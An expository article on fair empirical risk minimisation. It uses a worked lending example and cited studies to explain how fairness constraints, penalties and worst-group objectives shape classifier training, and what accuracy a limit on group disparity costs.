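# Fair empirical risk minimisation: training classifiers with fairness terms in the loss

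## Classifiers, groups and the ways their outcomes can differ

Fair empirical risk minimisation is a way of training classifiers, the statistical models that sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Ordinary training searches for the model with the lowest average loss, a measure of its mistakes, on past cases. The fair variant adds a term or a constraint that limits how far the model's decisions differ between groups, such as women and men. *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) calls its version Fair ERM. Such models also play a part in decisions about hiring, pretrial detention and child maltreatment screening, according to Oneto and Chiappa's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020).

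### Scores, mistakes and the average loss

A classifier applies a function f to an applicant's features x (income, payment history, loan amount) to get a real number f(x), the score, and then compares the score with a threshold to decide yes or no. FICO scores, which US lenders use to judge credit risk, run from 300 to 850, and a common cutoff for loans at the prime rate is 620 (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). In theoretical work it is simpler to set the threshold at zero, so that the sign of f(x) is the decision.

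The training data pair each applicant's features with a label y, which is +1 for someone who repays and −1 for someone who defaults. Suppose a lender has 1,000 such records. Group a has 800 applicants, of whom 400 would repay, and group b has 200, of whom 60 would repay. Classifier A approves 85% of the repayers in group a and 70% of those in group b, which are its true positive rates. It also approves 20% of the applicants who would default in group a and 10% of those in group b, which are its false positive rates.

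| Classifier A | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Repayers approved | 340 of 400 (85%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Defaulters approved | 80 of 400 (20%) | 14 of 140 (10%) |
| All approvals | 420 (52.5%) | 56 (28%) |
| Correct decisions | 660 (82.5%) | 168 (84%) |

Each combination of a group and a true label is a cell. The smallest cell contains the 60 repayers in group b. Across all four cells, classifier A makes 828 correct decisions, so its accuracy is 82.8%.

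A loss function puts a price on a single decision. The plainest one, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct decision. What the lender would like to minimise is the risk, meaning the expected loss over the whole population of future applicants, but nobody knows that distribution. The empirical risk takes its place. It is the average loss on the n training examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

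With the 0–1 loss, classifier A has an empirical risk of 172/1,000, or 0.172. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the function with the lowest empirical risk from some family.

Searching for that function directly is hard because the 0–1 loss is a step function. A small change in the model's parameters usually changes no decisions, so the number of mistakes stays the same and can't be used to tell which way to adjust the parameters. For many families of functions the problem is computationally intractable, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) recall in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. The standard remedy is to minimise a convex loss instead. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a procedure that keeps stepping downhill cannot get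 stuck at a worse one.

Work in this field often uses two convex losses, both functions of the margin m = y·f(x), which is positive when the decision is right and negative when it is wrong. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and logistic regression uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)).

| Margin m | 0–1 loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
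| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 1 | 4 | 3.05 |

If the score is linear in the model's parameters, the average of either loss is also convex in those parameters. However, as the table shows, a correct decision with a thin margin still incurs a loss, and one badly wrong decision adds as much loss as several narrow mistakes. The model that minimises the hinge loss therefore need not be the one with the fewest errors.

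Bartlett and colleagues worked out when another loss can safely replace classification error in training. They call a loss classification-calibrated if, for any applicant whose chance of repaying is not exactly one half, a score with the wrong sign always has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. The hinge loss is calibrated. For an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying, a score of +1 gives an expected hinge loss of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, while a score of zero gives 1, a score of −1 gives 1.4, and no score at or below zero gives less than 1. For calibrated losses, they prove an inequality that relates the error rate to the expected loss, or risk. With the hinge loss, a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible error rate by no more than its hinge risk exceeds the lowest possible hinge risk. Both minimums are taken over all functions. The guarantee is weaker within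 a narrow family, such as linear scores, because the lowest hinge risk in the family may be well above the lowest possible one.

### Three ways to measure a difference between groups

The average loss does not refer to groups. Group b makes up a fifth of the applicants and contributes a fifth of the terms in the sum, so a model can produce bad outcomes for its members while adding little to the total. To limit this, we first need to define "bad outcomes". Ŷ = 1 denotes an approval and G denotes the group.

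Demographic parity is the requirement

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b),

that is, equal rates of positive decisions in every group. A lender who follows it approves the same share of applicants from each group, whatever share of them would repay. Classifier A approves 52.5% of group a and 28% of group b, a disparity of 24.5 percentage points. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe demographic parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Classifier A's ratio is 53%.

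Equal opportunity applies the comparison only to people with a positive label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).

The lender must approve repayers at the same rate in both groups, but its approval rates for defaulters can differ. Classifier A's approval rates for repayers differ by 85 − 70 = 15 percentage points. Approving nine more of the 60 repayers in group b would close this gap.

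Equalized odds adds the matching condition for people who would default:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and y = −1.

True positive rates and false positive rates must both agree. Classifier A misses on both counts, by 15 points and by 10.

These gaps don't show up in accuracy. Classifier A is slightly more accurate on group b (84% against 82.5%), because most of that group would default and the classifier reliably refuses defaulters, but repayers in group b still have the worse chance of a loan. Low disparity doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a classifier that refuses everybody has no disparity by any of the three measures and is right about 54% of the time.

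Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in response to two objections to demographic parity, which they credit to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. The first is that demographic parity rules out perfect prediction. A lender who could foresee every outcome would approve 50% of group a and 30% of group b, leaving a demographic parity gap of 20 points. The second is that it permits careless treatment of one group. Suppose the lender keeps classifier A for group a but approves applicants in group b at random with probability 52.5%. The approval rates now match, but a repayer in group b has a 52.5% chance of a loan, down from 70% under classifier A, and the equal opportunity gap grows from 15 points to 32.5.

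These objections hold only if the labels are trustworthy, which is not always the case. Oneto and Chiappa discuss COMPAS, a tool used in Broward County, Florida, to assess the risk posed by defendants before trial. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the tool's false positive rate was 44.9% for black defendants and 23.5% for white ones. The developer, Equivant, replied that the tool had predictive parity at key thresholds, meaning that among people rated above the threshold, a similar share of each group reoffended. Oneto and Chiappa argue that both sides overlooked where the data came from. Police patrols concentrate on a few neighbourhoods, often poor and non-white, so race can affect the recorded outcome. A model that predicted those records perfectly would satisfy equalized odds while reproducing that effect. Demographic parity does not use labels, so it avoids this particular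 problem.

Statistics alone cannot show which situation one is in. Hardt and colleagues construct two hypothetical populations with the same joint distribution of scores, labels and groups. In one, the most accurate score relies on a feature that only indicates group membership, such as the language spoken at home, while in the other it relies on wealth, which in that population directly determines repayment. Most people would judge the two scores differently, but any test that uses only scores, labels and groups must give the same result for both.

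The measures also differ in how much they cost a lender. In the same paper, Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with race as the group, and computed the most profitable cutoffs under each rule for a lender who breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds is expensive because the scores predict default less well for some groups than for others, and the rule forces the lender to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive for the lender to collect better data, since the lender bears the cost of poor prediction. The percentages are illustrative, because "default" here means falling 90 days behind on any account, which is far more common than default on a new loan.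 The researchers chose this definition partly because it brings out the contrast between the rules.

A training method cannot guarantee exact equality on finite data, as Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*. Practitioners instead measure the disparity and try to keep it small.

### When mistakes have different prices

The lender in that calculation does not regard all mistakes as equal, and most real decision-makers do not either. Cost-sensitive classification covers this case. Let a missed positive (a refused repayer) cost 1 − α and a false positive (an approved defaulter) cost α, with α between 0 and 1, and let correct decisions cost nothing. For an applicant who repays with probability p, approval has an expected cost of α(1 − p) and refusal an expected cost of (1 − α)p. Approval is cheaper when

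α(1 − p) < (1 − α)p,

and since αp cancels on both sides, this is the same as p > α. The best threshold on the probability is α itself. At α = 0.5 the rule reduces to minimising the number of mistakes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form, in which the threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two error costs, and points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

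For a lender who breaks even at 82%, α is 0.82, and approving a defaulter costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing a repayer. Classifier A refuses 78 repayers and approves 94 defaulters. If refusing a repayer costs one unit, these errors cost 78 + 94 × 82/18, or about 506 units. Refusing all 1,000 applicants would cost 460, so this lender would do better to refuse everyone than to use classifier A, despite its accuracy of 82.8%.

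The lender can account for the costs by estimating probabilities in the ordinary way and then moving the threshold, or by weighting the training examples so that mistakes on defaulters count for more. Song and colleagues give a check for the weighted loss, which requires that at a score of zero the loss for positives falls and the loss for negatives rises, with slopes in the ratio 1 − α to α. Multiplying the logistic loss by 1 − α for repayers and by α for defaulters passes this check. Elkan prefers moving the threshold for decision trees and for Bayesian classifiers, which model each class separately, because changing the balance of the training examples has little effect on what those methods learn.

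Penalties may also vary from one applicant to the next. Agarwal and colleagues add a fairness requirement to an otherwise ordinary training run by giving each training example its own penalties for a yes and for a no.

### Where the group enters

A group-aware classifier can use group membership when it predicts. For example, it can apply a lower cutoff to group b so that 85% of that group's repayers get loans, though this also approves more of its defaulters. A group-blind classifier uses only the other features to predict, but its training procedure still needs group membership to measure the disparity. Sometimes a lender has to use a group-blind classifier because the law restricts the use of the attribute or because applicants do not report it.

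Withholding the group attribute from a classifier does little by itself to make it fair. Other features often reveal the group, as a postcode may reveal race, so the model can still infer much of the attribute. In the credit score study, a single cutoff for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. A group-blind fair classifier therefore differs from an ordinary one in how it is trained.

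Developers can also address unfairness before or after training. Some methods transform the features or examples beforehand so that any standard algorithm can use them. Others adjust the trained model's decisions afterwards. Hardt and colleagues, for example, set separate cutoffs for each group, which requires only aggregate statistics and no change to the training process. Agarwal and colleagues object that altering the data still led to substantially unfair classifiers in their experiments. They add that adjusting decisions afterwards has provable guarantees but requires the group at prediction time and may miss the most accurate fair classifier. Fair empirical risk minimisation is applied during training. It can produce a group-blind model and weigh accuracy against disparity directly, but the developer has to change the training procedure and know the group of each training example.

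## Writing the objective: a constraint, a penalty or the worst-off group

A developer can put group outcomes into the training objective by capping the disparity between groups, adding a penalty for it to the loss, or minimising the loss of the worst-off group. These approaches can produce different models from the same data.

### Capping the disparity

Donini and colleagues start from a cap. Write R̂(f | +, g) for the average loss on the positives of group g, which in the lending example are the repayers in that group. Their problem is to

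minimise R̂(f) over f in F, subject to |R̂(f | +, a) − R̂(f | +, b)| ≤ ε,

where F is the family of allowed functions and ε, the tolerance, lies between 0 and 1. With the 0–1 loss, the average loss on a group's repayers is simply the share of them that the lender refuses, so for classifier A the left-hand side is its equal opportunity gap, 0.15. At ε = 0 the constraint is equal opportunity itself. Adding the same condition for the negatives gives equalized odds.

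A lender who sets ε at 0.05 cannot use classifier A. Suppose that training can also produce a classifier B:

| Classifier B | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 332 of 400 (83%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Defaulters approved | 80 of 400 (20%) | 21 of 140 (15%) |
| Mistakes | 148 | 33 |

Classifier B makes 181 mistakes, nine more than A, but its gap is only 3 points. If these are the only two candidates, the lender gets B when the tolerance is at least 0.03 but below 0.15, and A when it is 0.15 or more.

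Donini and colleagues also write the constraint with the linear loss, (1 − y·f(x))/2, in place of the 0–1 loss. For repayers y is 1, so the groups' average losses differ by half as much as their average scores, and a tolerance of zero requires repayers in both groups to have the same average score. Among repayers, the score is then uncorrelated with group membership. Unlike the version with the 0–1 loss, this constraint is convex if the score is linear in the model's parameters.

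Equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates among repayers, though. If every repayer in group a scores 0.5, while half of those in group b score 2 and half score −1, both averages are 0.5, but the lender approves all of the first group and half of the second. In practice, how closely the two conditions agree varies. Donini and colleagues trained group-blind linear support vector machines with the average-score constraint at zero tolerance (ε = 0). On Adult, a census dataset where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the equal opportunity gap between men and women on test data fell from 10 points to 1, and accuracy fell from 78% to 75%. On a dataset about drug use, the gap between ethnic groups fell from 25 points to 10, with accuracy unchanged at 79%.

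A constraint is attractive because, with the 0–1 loss, its setting has a plain meaning. A regulator or a bank's board can discuss a limit of 5 percentage points without knowing anything about the training algorithm. However, the limit does not show how much accuracy is lost by imposing it, and a strict one may leave only useless models. If the lender in the example sets ε below 0.03, neither A nor B meets the limit, which may leave only a trivial classifier, such as one that refuses everyone.

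### Many groups, and numbers instead of classes

With more than two groups there are more differences to limit. At zero tolerance this is straightforward: k groups need k − 1 equations, each setting one group's average loss equal to that of the first. For positive tolerances, Oneto, Donini and Pontil (2019), in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, combine all the differences into one number. They sort the labels into K bins and the sensitive attribute into Q bins, so that every cell has a label bin k and a group q, and require

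(1/KQ²) · Σₖ Σₚ,q |R(f | k, p) − R(f | k, q)| ≤ ε.

The sum runs over every label bin and every ordered pair of groups. With two labels, two groups, the 0–1 loss and ε = 0, the condition becomes equalized odds. It also covers regression, in which the model predicts a number, and a continuous attribute such as income, once the developer has chosen where to divide it into groups.

The tolerance in this formula limits the average gap, not the largest one. For classifier A, whose gaps are 15 and 10 points, the sum counts each gap twice and comes to 0.5. Dividing by KQ² = 8 gives 0.0625. (Oneto and colleagues drop the division when they turn the definition into an optimisation problem, so there ε limits the sum.) The average can also be small when one group does much worse than the others. If nine out of ten groups have identical losses and the tenth group's loss is 30 points higher, the average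 over all 100 ordered pairs is 5.4 points.

Oneto and colleagues tested the method on regression. One task was to predict the first-semester grades of 5,000 students at the University of Genoa, with gender as the sensitive attribute and the grades divided into ten bins. They measured disparity by comparing how often predictions fell into the correct bin for each gender. The results below are for their nonlinear group-blind model.

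| Tolerance | Average error | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1% | 0.06 |
| 0.005 | 13.9% | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 13.7% | 0.12 |
| No constraint | 13.7% | 0.12 |

A tolerance of 0.01 made no difference to either figure. The solver's constraint uses average predictions instead of bin counts, so its scale differs from that of the reported disparity. On this task, halving the disparity raised the error by only 0.4 points. The number of bins had a much larger effect. With 20 bins and zero tolerance, the disparity fell to 0.03, but the error rose to 22.4%. (The 0.03 and the 0.06 are not strictly comparable, because the disparity is defined by the bins.) Finer bins impose more conditions, and Oneto and colleagues advise treating values within one bin as indistinguishable for the purpose at hand.

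The same template also works with measures of inequality that are not based on groups. *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* (Jin, Gim and colleagues, 2023) replaces the gap with an index economists use to measure income inequality. Each person receives a benefit of c for a correct decision, c + a for a false positive and c − a for a false negative. The constraint limits how unequal these benefits are across all individuals. The index splits exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them, so it shows how much of the total comes from differences between groups.

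In the lending example, with c = 2, a = 1 and the version of the index based on squared benefits, classifier A scores 0.0211, and the difference between groups contributes less than 1% of that. Classifier B has a much smaller equal opportunity gap but scores slightly worse, at 0.0221, because it makes more mistakes in total. A developer concerned about the gap between groups would have to constrain the between-group part of the index by itself.

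### Charging for the disparity

Instead of a cap, the developer can add the disparity to the loss:

minimise R̂(f) + λ · D(f),

where D(f) is the disparity as a fraction and λ ≥ 0 is the penalty weight. For the two classifiers, with D as the equal opportunity gap, the objective is

A: 0.172 + 0.15λ
B: 0.181 + 0.03λ.

B has the lower value when 0.12λ exceeds 0.009, or when λ exceeds 0.075. This threshold is the increase in error rate per unit of disparity removed. Moving from A to B adds nine mistakes per 1,000 applicants and removes 12 points of disparity, which is 0.75 extra mistakes per 1,000 applicants for each point. A lender who would accept more than that should prefer B.

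λ is an exchange rate between loss and unfairness, so its meaning depends on the units of both. For the lender who breaks even at an 82% chance of repayment, A's mistakes cost about 506 units and B's about 540. If the objective uses cost per applicant instead of the error rate, B beats A only when λ exceeds about 0.28. The critical value changes again if the developer trains with the logistic loss, or sums the losses instead of averaging them. A λ that worked on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the right value on another.

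Too large a λ is also a problem. Refusing everyone makes 460 mistakes and has no gap, so its objective is 0.46 at any λ. It beats B when λ is greater than 0.279/0.03 = 9.3. The useful values in this example span a wide range, from 0.075 to 9.3, but real training can be more sensitive to λ. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) proposes building the constraints into the model, and compares this with penalising the squared difference between groups' average scores on loan default data. Across 25 splits of the data, small increases in λ often produced a model that predicted default for everybody or for nobody, and the remaining disparity often varied widely between validation and test data. An absolute-value penalty behaved the same way. The researchers gave up tuning λ on this dataset and fixed it at 1,000.

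The penalty is convenient because it needs no special solver. Any method that can minimise the loss can in principle minimise the loss plus one more term, and training with different values of λ produces a range of models to choose from. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) describes this range precisely for a lender who maximises profit minus a penalty on the difference in approval rates or true positive rates. The best policies are always score cutoffs. As λ increases from 0 without limit, they move from the most profitable policy to the one that exactly satisfies the constraint.

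### Which λ goes with which ε

Every exact solution of a penalised problem also solves a constrained one. If f minimises R̂ + λD for some positive λ, then f also minimises R̂ subject to D ≤ ε, where ε = D(f). Any classifier with a disparity of at most ε and a lower R̂ would have a lower penalised objective than f, which contradicts the choice of f.

A larger λ also never raises the disparity. Let f₁ be the minimiser at λ₁ and f₂ the minimiser at a larger λ₂. Then

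R̂(f₁) + λ₁D(f₁) ≤ R̂(f₂) + λ₁D(f₂)
R̂(f₂) + λ₂D(f₂) ≤ R̂(f₁) + λ₂D(f₁).

Adding the two lines and cancelling the risks leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(D(f₂) − D(f₁)) ≤ 0, so D(f₂) cannot exceed D(f₁). A developer with a target disparity can therefore search for λ by bisection. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses an algorithm of this kind to trace the trade-off curve, which gives the lowest error achievable at each level of disparity.

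Going from ε to λ is harder. The standard tool is the Lagrangian,

R̂(f) + λ(D(f) − ε),

which, for fixed λ, differs from the penalised objective only by the constant λε. *FairGBM* (2022), a method for training ensembles of decision trees under fairness constraints, uses the common description of this as a game. One player chooses the model to make the Lagrangian small, while the other chooses λ to make it large, which means raising λ whenever the disparity exceeds ε. A saddle point is a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone, and the model at a saddle point solves the constrained problem.

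A saddle point exists if the risk and the constraint are convex and some model satisfies the constraint with room to spare. A model that gives everyone the same score has no disparity, so the second condition holds for any positive ε. When both conditions hold, each ε has a matching λ, equal to the steepness of the trade-off curve at that point, which is how much the risk would fall per unit of extra tolerance. If the unconstrained model already satisfies the limit, λ is zero.

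Without convexity, there may be no λ for which the penalised objective selects a good model. Suppose classifier C approves 84% of the repayers in group a and 75% of those in group b, a gap of 9 points, and makes 178 mistakes. No other candidate has both a smaller gap and fewer mistakes, and a lender with a tolerance of 0.10 would choose C. But the penalised objective doesn't select C at any λ, as the table shows (lowest values in italics).

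| λ | A (172 mistakes, gap 15) | C (178 mistakes, gap 9) | B (181 mistakes, gap 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *0.1720* | 0.1780 | 0.1810 |
| 0.05 | *0.1795* | 0.1825 | 0.1825 |
| 0.075 | *0.18325* | 0.18475 | *0.18325* |
| 0.10 | 0.1870 | 0.1870 | *0.1840* |
| 0.20 | 0.2020 | 0.1960 | *0.1870* |

C beats A only if λ is above 0.10 and beats B only if λ is below 0.05, so no λ makes C the best of the three. In a plot of mistakes against disparity, C lies above the straight line from A to B. Minimising a weighted sum is equivalent to moving a line of fixed slope towards the curve until it touches, and it always touches A or B before it reaches C.

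The tie at λ = 0.075 is also a problem, because the objective gives no reason to prefer A or B even though their disparities differ by 12 points. *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) warns that such ties can occur in models with non-convex losses, such as neural networks, and that a saddle point may not exist, so training may have nothing to converge to.

Randomisation can fill the dent. If the lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant and uses A on heads and B on tails, the expected number of mistakes is 176.5 and the gap is 9 points, which is better than C. When every mixture of classifiers is available, the trade-off curve has no dents. Results about the true distribution that allow all possible classifiers are therefore more favourable to the penalty. Every classifier on that ideal curve minimises R + λD for some λ, as proved in the 2026 paper on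 soft labels. Song and colleagues use a similar lemma by Menon and Williamson, which covers demographic parity and equal opportunity, with the limit on either the difference or the ratio of the groups' rates. In each case, a suitable λ turns the constraint into a reward for scores that predict group membership badly. Limiting the ratio instead of the difference changes only the weights on the two kinds of mistake in that prediction.

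A developer who needs a single deterministic model can combine the two aims differently. *What is Fair?* (2019) draws on a result from multi-objective optimisation that minimising the largest of several weighted shortfalls can reach every point of a continuous curve, including its non-convex parts. In the example, let the objective be the larger of D(f) and 15 times the excess error over A. It equals 0.15 for A, 0.135 for B and 0.09 for C, so minimising it selects C.

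### Minimising the loss of the worst-off group

A maximum can also take the place of the average loss. The worst-group objective is

minimise over f the largest of R̂(f | a), R̂(f | b), …,

where R̂(f | g) is the average loss over all members of group g. There is no disparity term, and group size has no influence, so a group that makes up 1% of the data can determine the result. Less extreme versions multiply each group's loss by a chosen weight.

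Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness Risk Measures*, place this objective and the penalty in one family. They treat the groups' losses like the possible losses on a portfolio and summarise them by their mean plus a measure of their spread. The summary must satisfy seven axioms, largely borrowed from mathematical finance. One requires that unequal group losses count as worse than equal ones with the same mean. Another, monotonicity, requires that the summary never improves when some group's loss rises and no group's loss falls. When the summary is both monotone and convex, a convex loss function leads to a convex training problem.

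These axioms exclude some natural choices, such as the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. This objective is convex but can violate monotonicity, although Williamson and Menon reject it for violating convexity. For two groups of equal weight and a multiple of 2, losses of 0.1 and 0.3 score 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, while losses of 0.3 and 0.3 score 0.3. Minimising the score would therefore favour raising the better-off group's loss without lowering the other group's.

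Their own proposal is the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst part of the list. For a level q between 0 and 1, it averages the worst 1 − q of the groups. Take four equally weighted groups with losses of 0.10, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.30. At q = 0 the result is the plain mean, 0.18. At q = 0.5 it is the mean of the two worst groups, 0.25, and from q = 0.75 it is the largest loss, 0.30. Williamson and Menon link the two extremes to the philosophers' debate between John Harsanyi, who favoured the average, and John Rawls, who favoured the worst-off. The training problem is

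minimise over f and ρ: ρ + (1/(1 − q)) · average over groups of max(0, R̂(f | g) − ρ).

The solver finds the extra number ρ, a cutoff, along with the model, and only groups with losses above ρ affect the model's parameters. The problem stays convex with any number of groups if the loss is convex.

Williamson and Menon tried nine values of q on synthetic data and on Adult, with 100 random splits each. As q increased, the difference between the groups' losses shrank and their average rose. On a single split, some values of q gave a trade-off that compared well with the method of Donini and colleagues. However, these comparisons used the squared hinge loss from training, computed over both classes (repayers and defaulters in the lending example), whereas Donini and colleagues designed their method to equalise true positive rates. The experiment shows that q controls the trade-off between average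 loss and the difference in loss between groups, but not that the method reduces gaps in decisions.

A different dial acts on individual examples. In Xu and Dolatabadi (2025), in *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities*, the framework is called α-β fair machine learning. Each group has a weight α, and an example with loss ℓ contributes

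(1 + ℓ)^(1+β) / (1 + β).

The slope of this function is (1 + ℓ)^β, so at β = 2 the gradient from an example with a loss of 3 is 16 times as large as in ordinary training, while the gradient from an example with no loss is unchanged. With β = 0 and weights proportional to group size, the method reduces to minimising the average loss. As β grows without limit, the single worst example dominates, whichever group it belongs to, although Xu and Dolatabadi describe this limit as worst-group fairness. Targeting the worst group would require applying the power to each group's average loss.

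They tested the framework on Adult with education as the sensitive attribute, comparing people who hold a doctorate with everyone else. The gaps for logistic regression, in percentage points on test data, were:

| Objective | Accuracy gap | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (β = 0) | 17.5 | 28.5 | 10.4 |
| β = 1 | 15.9 | 31.5 | 13.1 |
| β = 2 | 14.5 | 34.5 | 16.0 |
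| Worst group | 8.1 | 48.3 | 32.2 |

As the accuracy gap narrowed, both of the other gaps grew, and under the worst-group objective the equal opportunity gap was three times its original size. A small neural network showed the same pattern. The test data include only 181 people with doctorates, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the change from the first row to the last is too large to attribute to chance. A likely cause is that most doctorate holders in the data earn more than $50,000, so making fewer mistakes about them means giving more positive decisions to a group that already received more of them.

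At β = 2 the framework also had higher overall accuracy than both ordinary training and the worst-group objective, and its worst-group accuracy fell between theirs. The exception was a neural network on the COMPAS data, where the framework also had higher worst-group accuracy than the worst-group objective. Xu and Dolatabadi suggest that the algorithm for the worst-group objective may have missed the optimum, since it is not guaranteed to find it when the loss is not convex.

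### Equal losses or low losses

Limiting a disparity and protecting the worst-off group are different aims. For example, one model might have a loss of 0.30 in both groups, while another has losses of 0.10 and 0.25. If the difference in loss is capped below 0.15, only the first model is allowed. The worst-group objective selects the second, because it has a lower loss for both groups.

Minimising the worst-off group's loss also equalises the two groups' losses if training can keep lowering the higher loss by raising the lower one. If one group is harder to predict, its loss may reach the lowest value that any model in the family can achieve while the other group's loss is still much lower, and the gap remains. *What is Fair?* allows for this by comparing each group's performance with that of a model trained on that group's data alone, so that a group counts as badly served only if it could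 have done better.

The answer also depends on which losses the developer counts. Over all applicants, classifier A's error rates are 17.5% in group a and 16% in group b, while B's are 18.5% and 16.5%. Group a is worse off under both classifiers, and the worst-group objective selects A because its error rate there is lower. If the developer counts only repayers, the highest refusal rate is 30% under A, in group b, and 20% under B, so the objective selects B. A lender concerned about creditworthy people being refused loans should apply the objective to the repayers in each group.

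## How much accuracy a limit on disparity costs at best

Suppose a lender trains a model with a disparity limit of 5 points and finds that it makes two more mistakes per hundred applicants than the old one. A better algorithm might have avoided some of those mistakes, while the rest follow from the limit itself. To separate the two, theorists assume they know the true distribution and look for the classifier with the lowest error among all those within the limit, called the Bayes-optimal fair classifier. No trained model within the limit can do better on average, so the smallest loss of accuracy the limit can cause is the difference between this classifier's error and that of the best classifier without the limit.

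### A threshold for each group

Let p be an applicant's chance of repaying, given everything the classifier may use. Without a limit on disparity, the most accurate rule approves everyone with p above 1/2. We can find how a limit on the demographic parity gap changes this rule by working out how one approval changes the penalised objective R + λD. Here D is the approval rate in group a, the group with the higher rate, minus the approval rate in group b, and π_a and π_b are the groups' shares of the population.

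Approving an applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − p and refusing is a mistake with probability p, so an approval changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2p. It also moves the gap, and it moves it more in a small group, where each person counts for a larger part of the rate. Counted in mistakes, an approval in group a adds λ/π_a to the objective and an approval in group b takes off λ/π_b. The lender should approve whenever the total is negative, which means

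group a: p > 1/2 + λ/(2π_a)
group b: p > 1/2 − λ/(2π_b).

This is the usual rule with a higher threshold for group a and a lower one for group b. The lender can raise λ from zero until the gap is within the tolerance. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived rules of this kind for limits that allow some disparity. Hardt and colleagues, among others, had already studied the best classifier under exact equality.

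An example with two equally large groups, a and b, shows how much the thresholds reduce accuracy. The chance of repaying is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.0 in group a, and between 0 and 0.8 in group b. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 62.5% of group a and 37.5% of group b. The error rate is 28.75% in both groups, even though the lender knows every applicant's chance exactly, because many applicants' chances are far from both 0 and 1.

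Moving the two thresholds apart, to 0.5 + s and 0.5 − s, changes the decision for a fraction s/0.8 of the applicants in each group. The first applicants affected have a chance very close to 50%, so the new decision is hardly worse than the old one. The last have a chance that differs from 50% by s, so changing their decisions adds 2s to the chance of a mistake. The average increase is s, so the error rises by s²/0.8, while the gap falls by 2s/0.8. Reducing the gap by r therefore raises the error by 0.2r².

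| Gap | Threshold, a | Threshold, b | Approved, a | Approved, b | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 28.75% |
| 12.5 points | 0.55 | 0.45 | 56.25% | 43.75% | 29.06% |
| 5 points | 0.58 | 0.42 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 29.55% |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% | 30.00% |

Removing the whole gap lowers accuracy by 1.25 points, while halving it lowers accuracy by about 0.31 points, a quarter as much. Removing the first point of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.002 points, and removing the last lowers it by almost 0.1.

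The exact square relationship depends on the even spread of chances, but the curve's general shape does not. Menon and Williamson prove that the trade-off curve is convex when disparity is measured as a difference between rates, so each further point of reduction in disparity lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Their proof does not cover limits on the ratio of the rates.

*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) points out that keeping accuracy as high as possible also requires each group's threshold shift to depend on the group's size. If group a made up 80% of the applicants in the example, the best thresholds for a gap of zero would be 0.54 and 0.34. Group b's threshold would move four times as far as group a's, and accuracy would fall by 0.8 percentage points. Keeping the thresholds at 0.6 and 0.4 would lower accuracy by 1.25 points.

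### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Under equal opportunity, an approval affects the gap only if the applicant repays. The charge for an approval is therefore multiplied by p. Let π_a⁺ and π_b⁺ be the shares of the whole population who are repayers in group a and in group b, which are 0.3 and 0.2 in the example. The rule becomes

group a: p > 1/(2 − λ/π_a⁺)
group b: p > 1/(2 + λ/π_b⁺).

With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 78.1% of the repayers in group a and 60.9% of those in group b. Thresholds of about 0.562 for group a and 0.429 for group b bring both rates to 71.3% and raise the error by 0.56 points, to 29.31%. That is less than half the increase under demographic parity, but the overall approval rates of the two groups still differ by about 8 points.

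Equalized odds happens to reduce accuracy by almost the same amount here, again about 0.56 points. Thresholds of about 0.567 and 0.433 give the groups equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates because the example is symmetric. In general, the lender can choose only one threshold per group, so if outcomes are harder to predict in one group than in the other, there may be no useful pair of thresholds that equalizes both rates.

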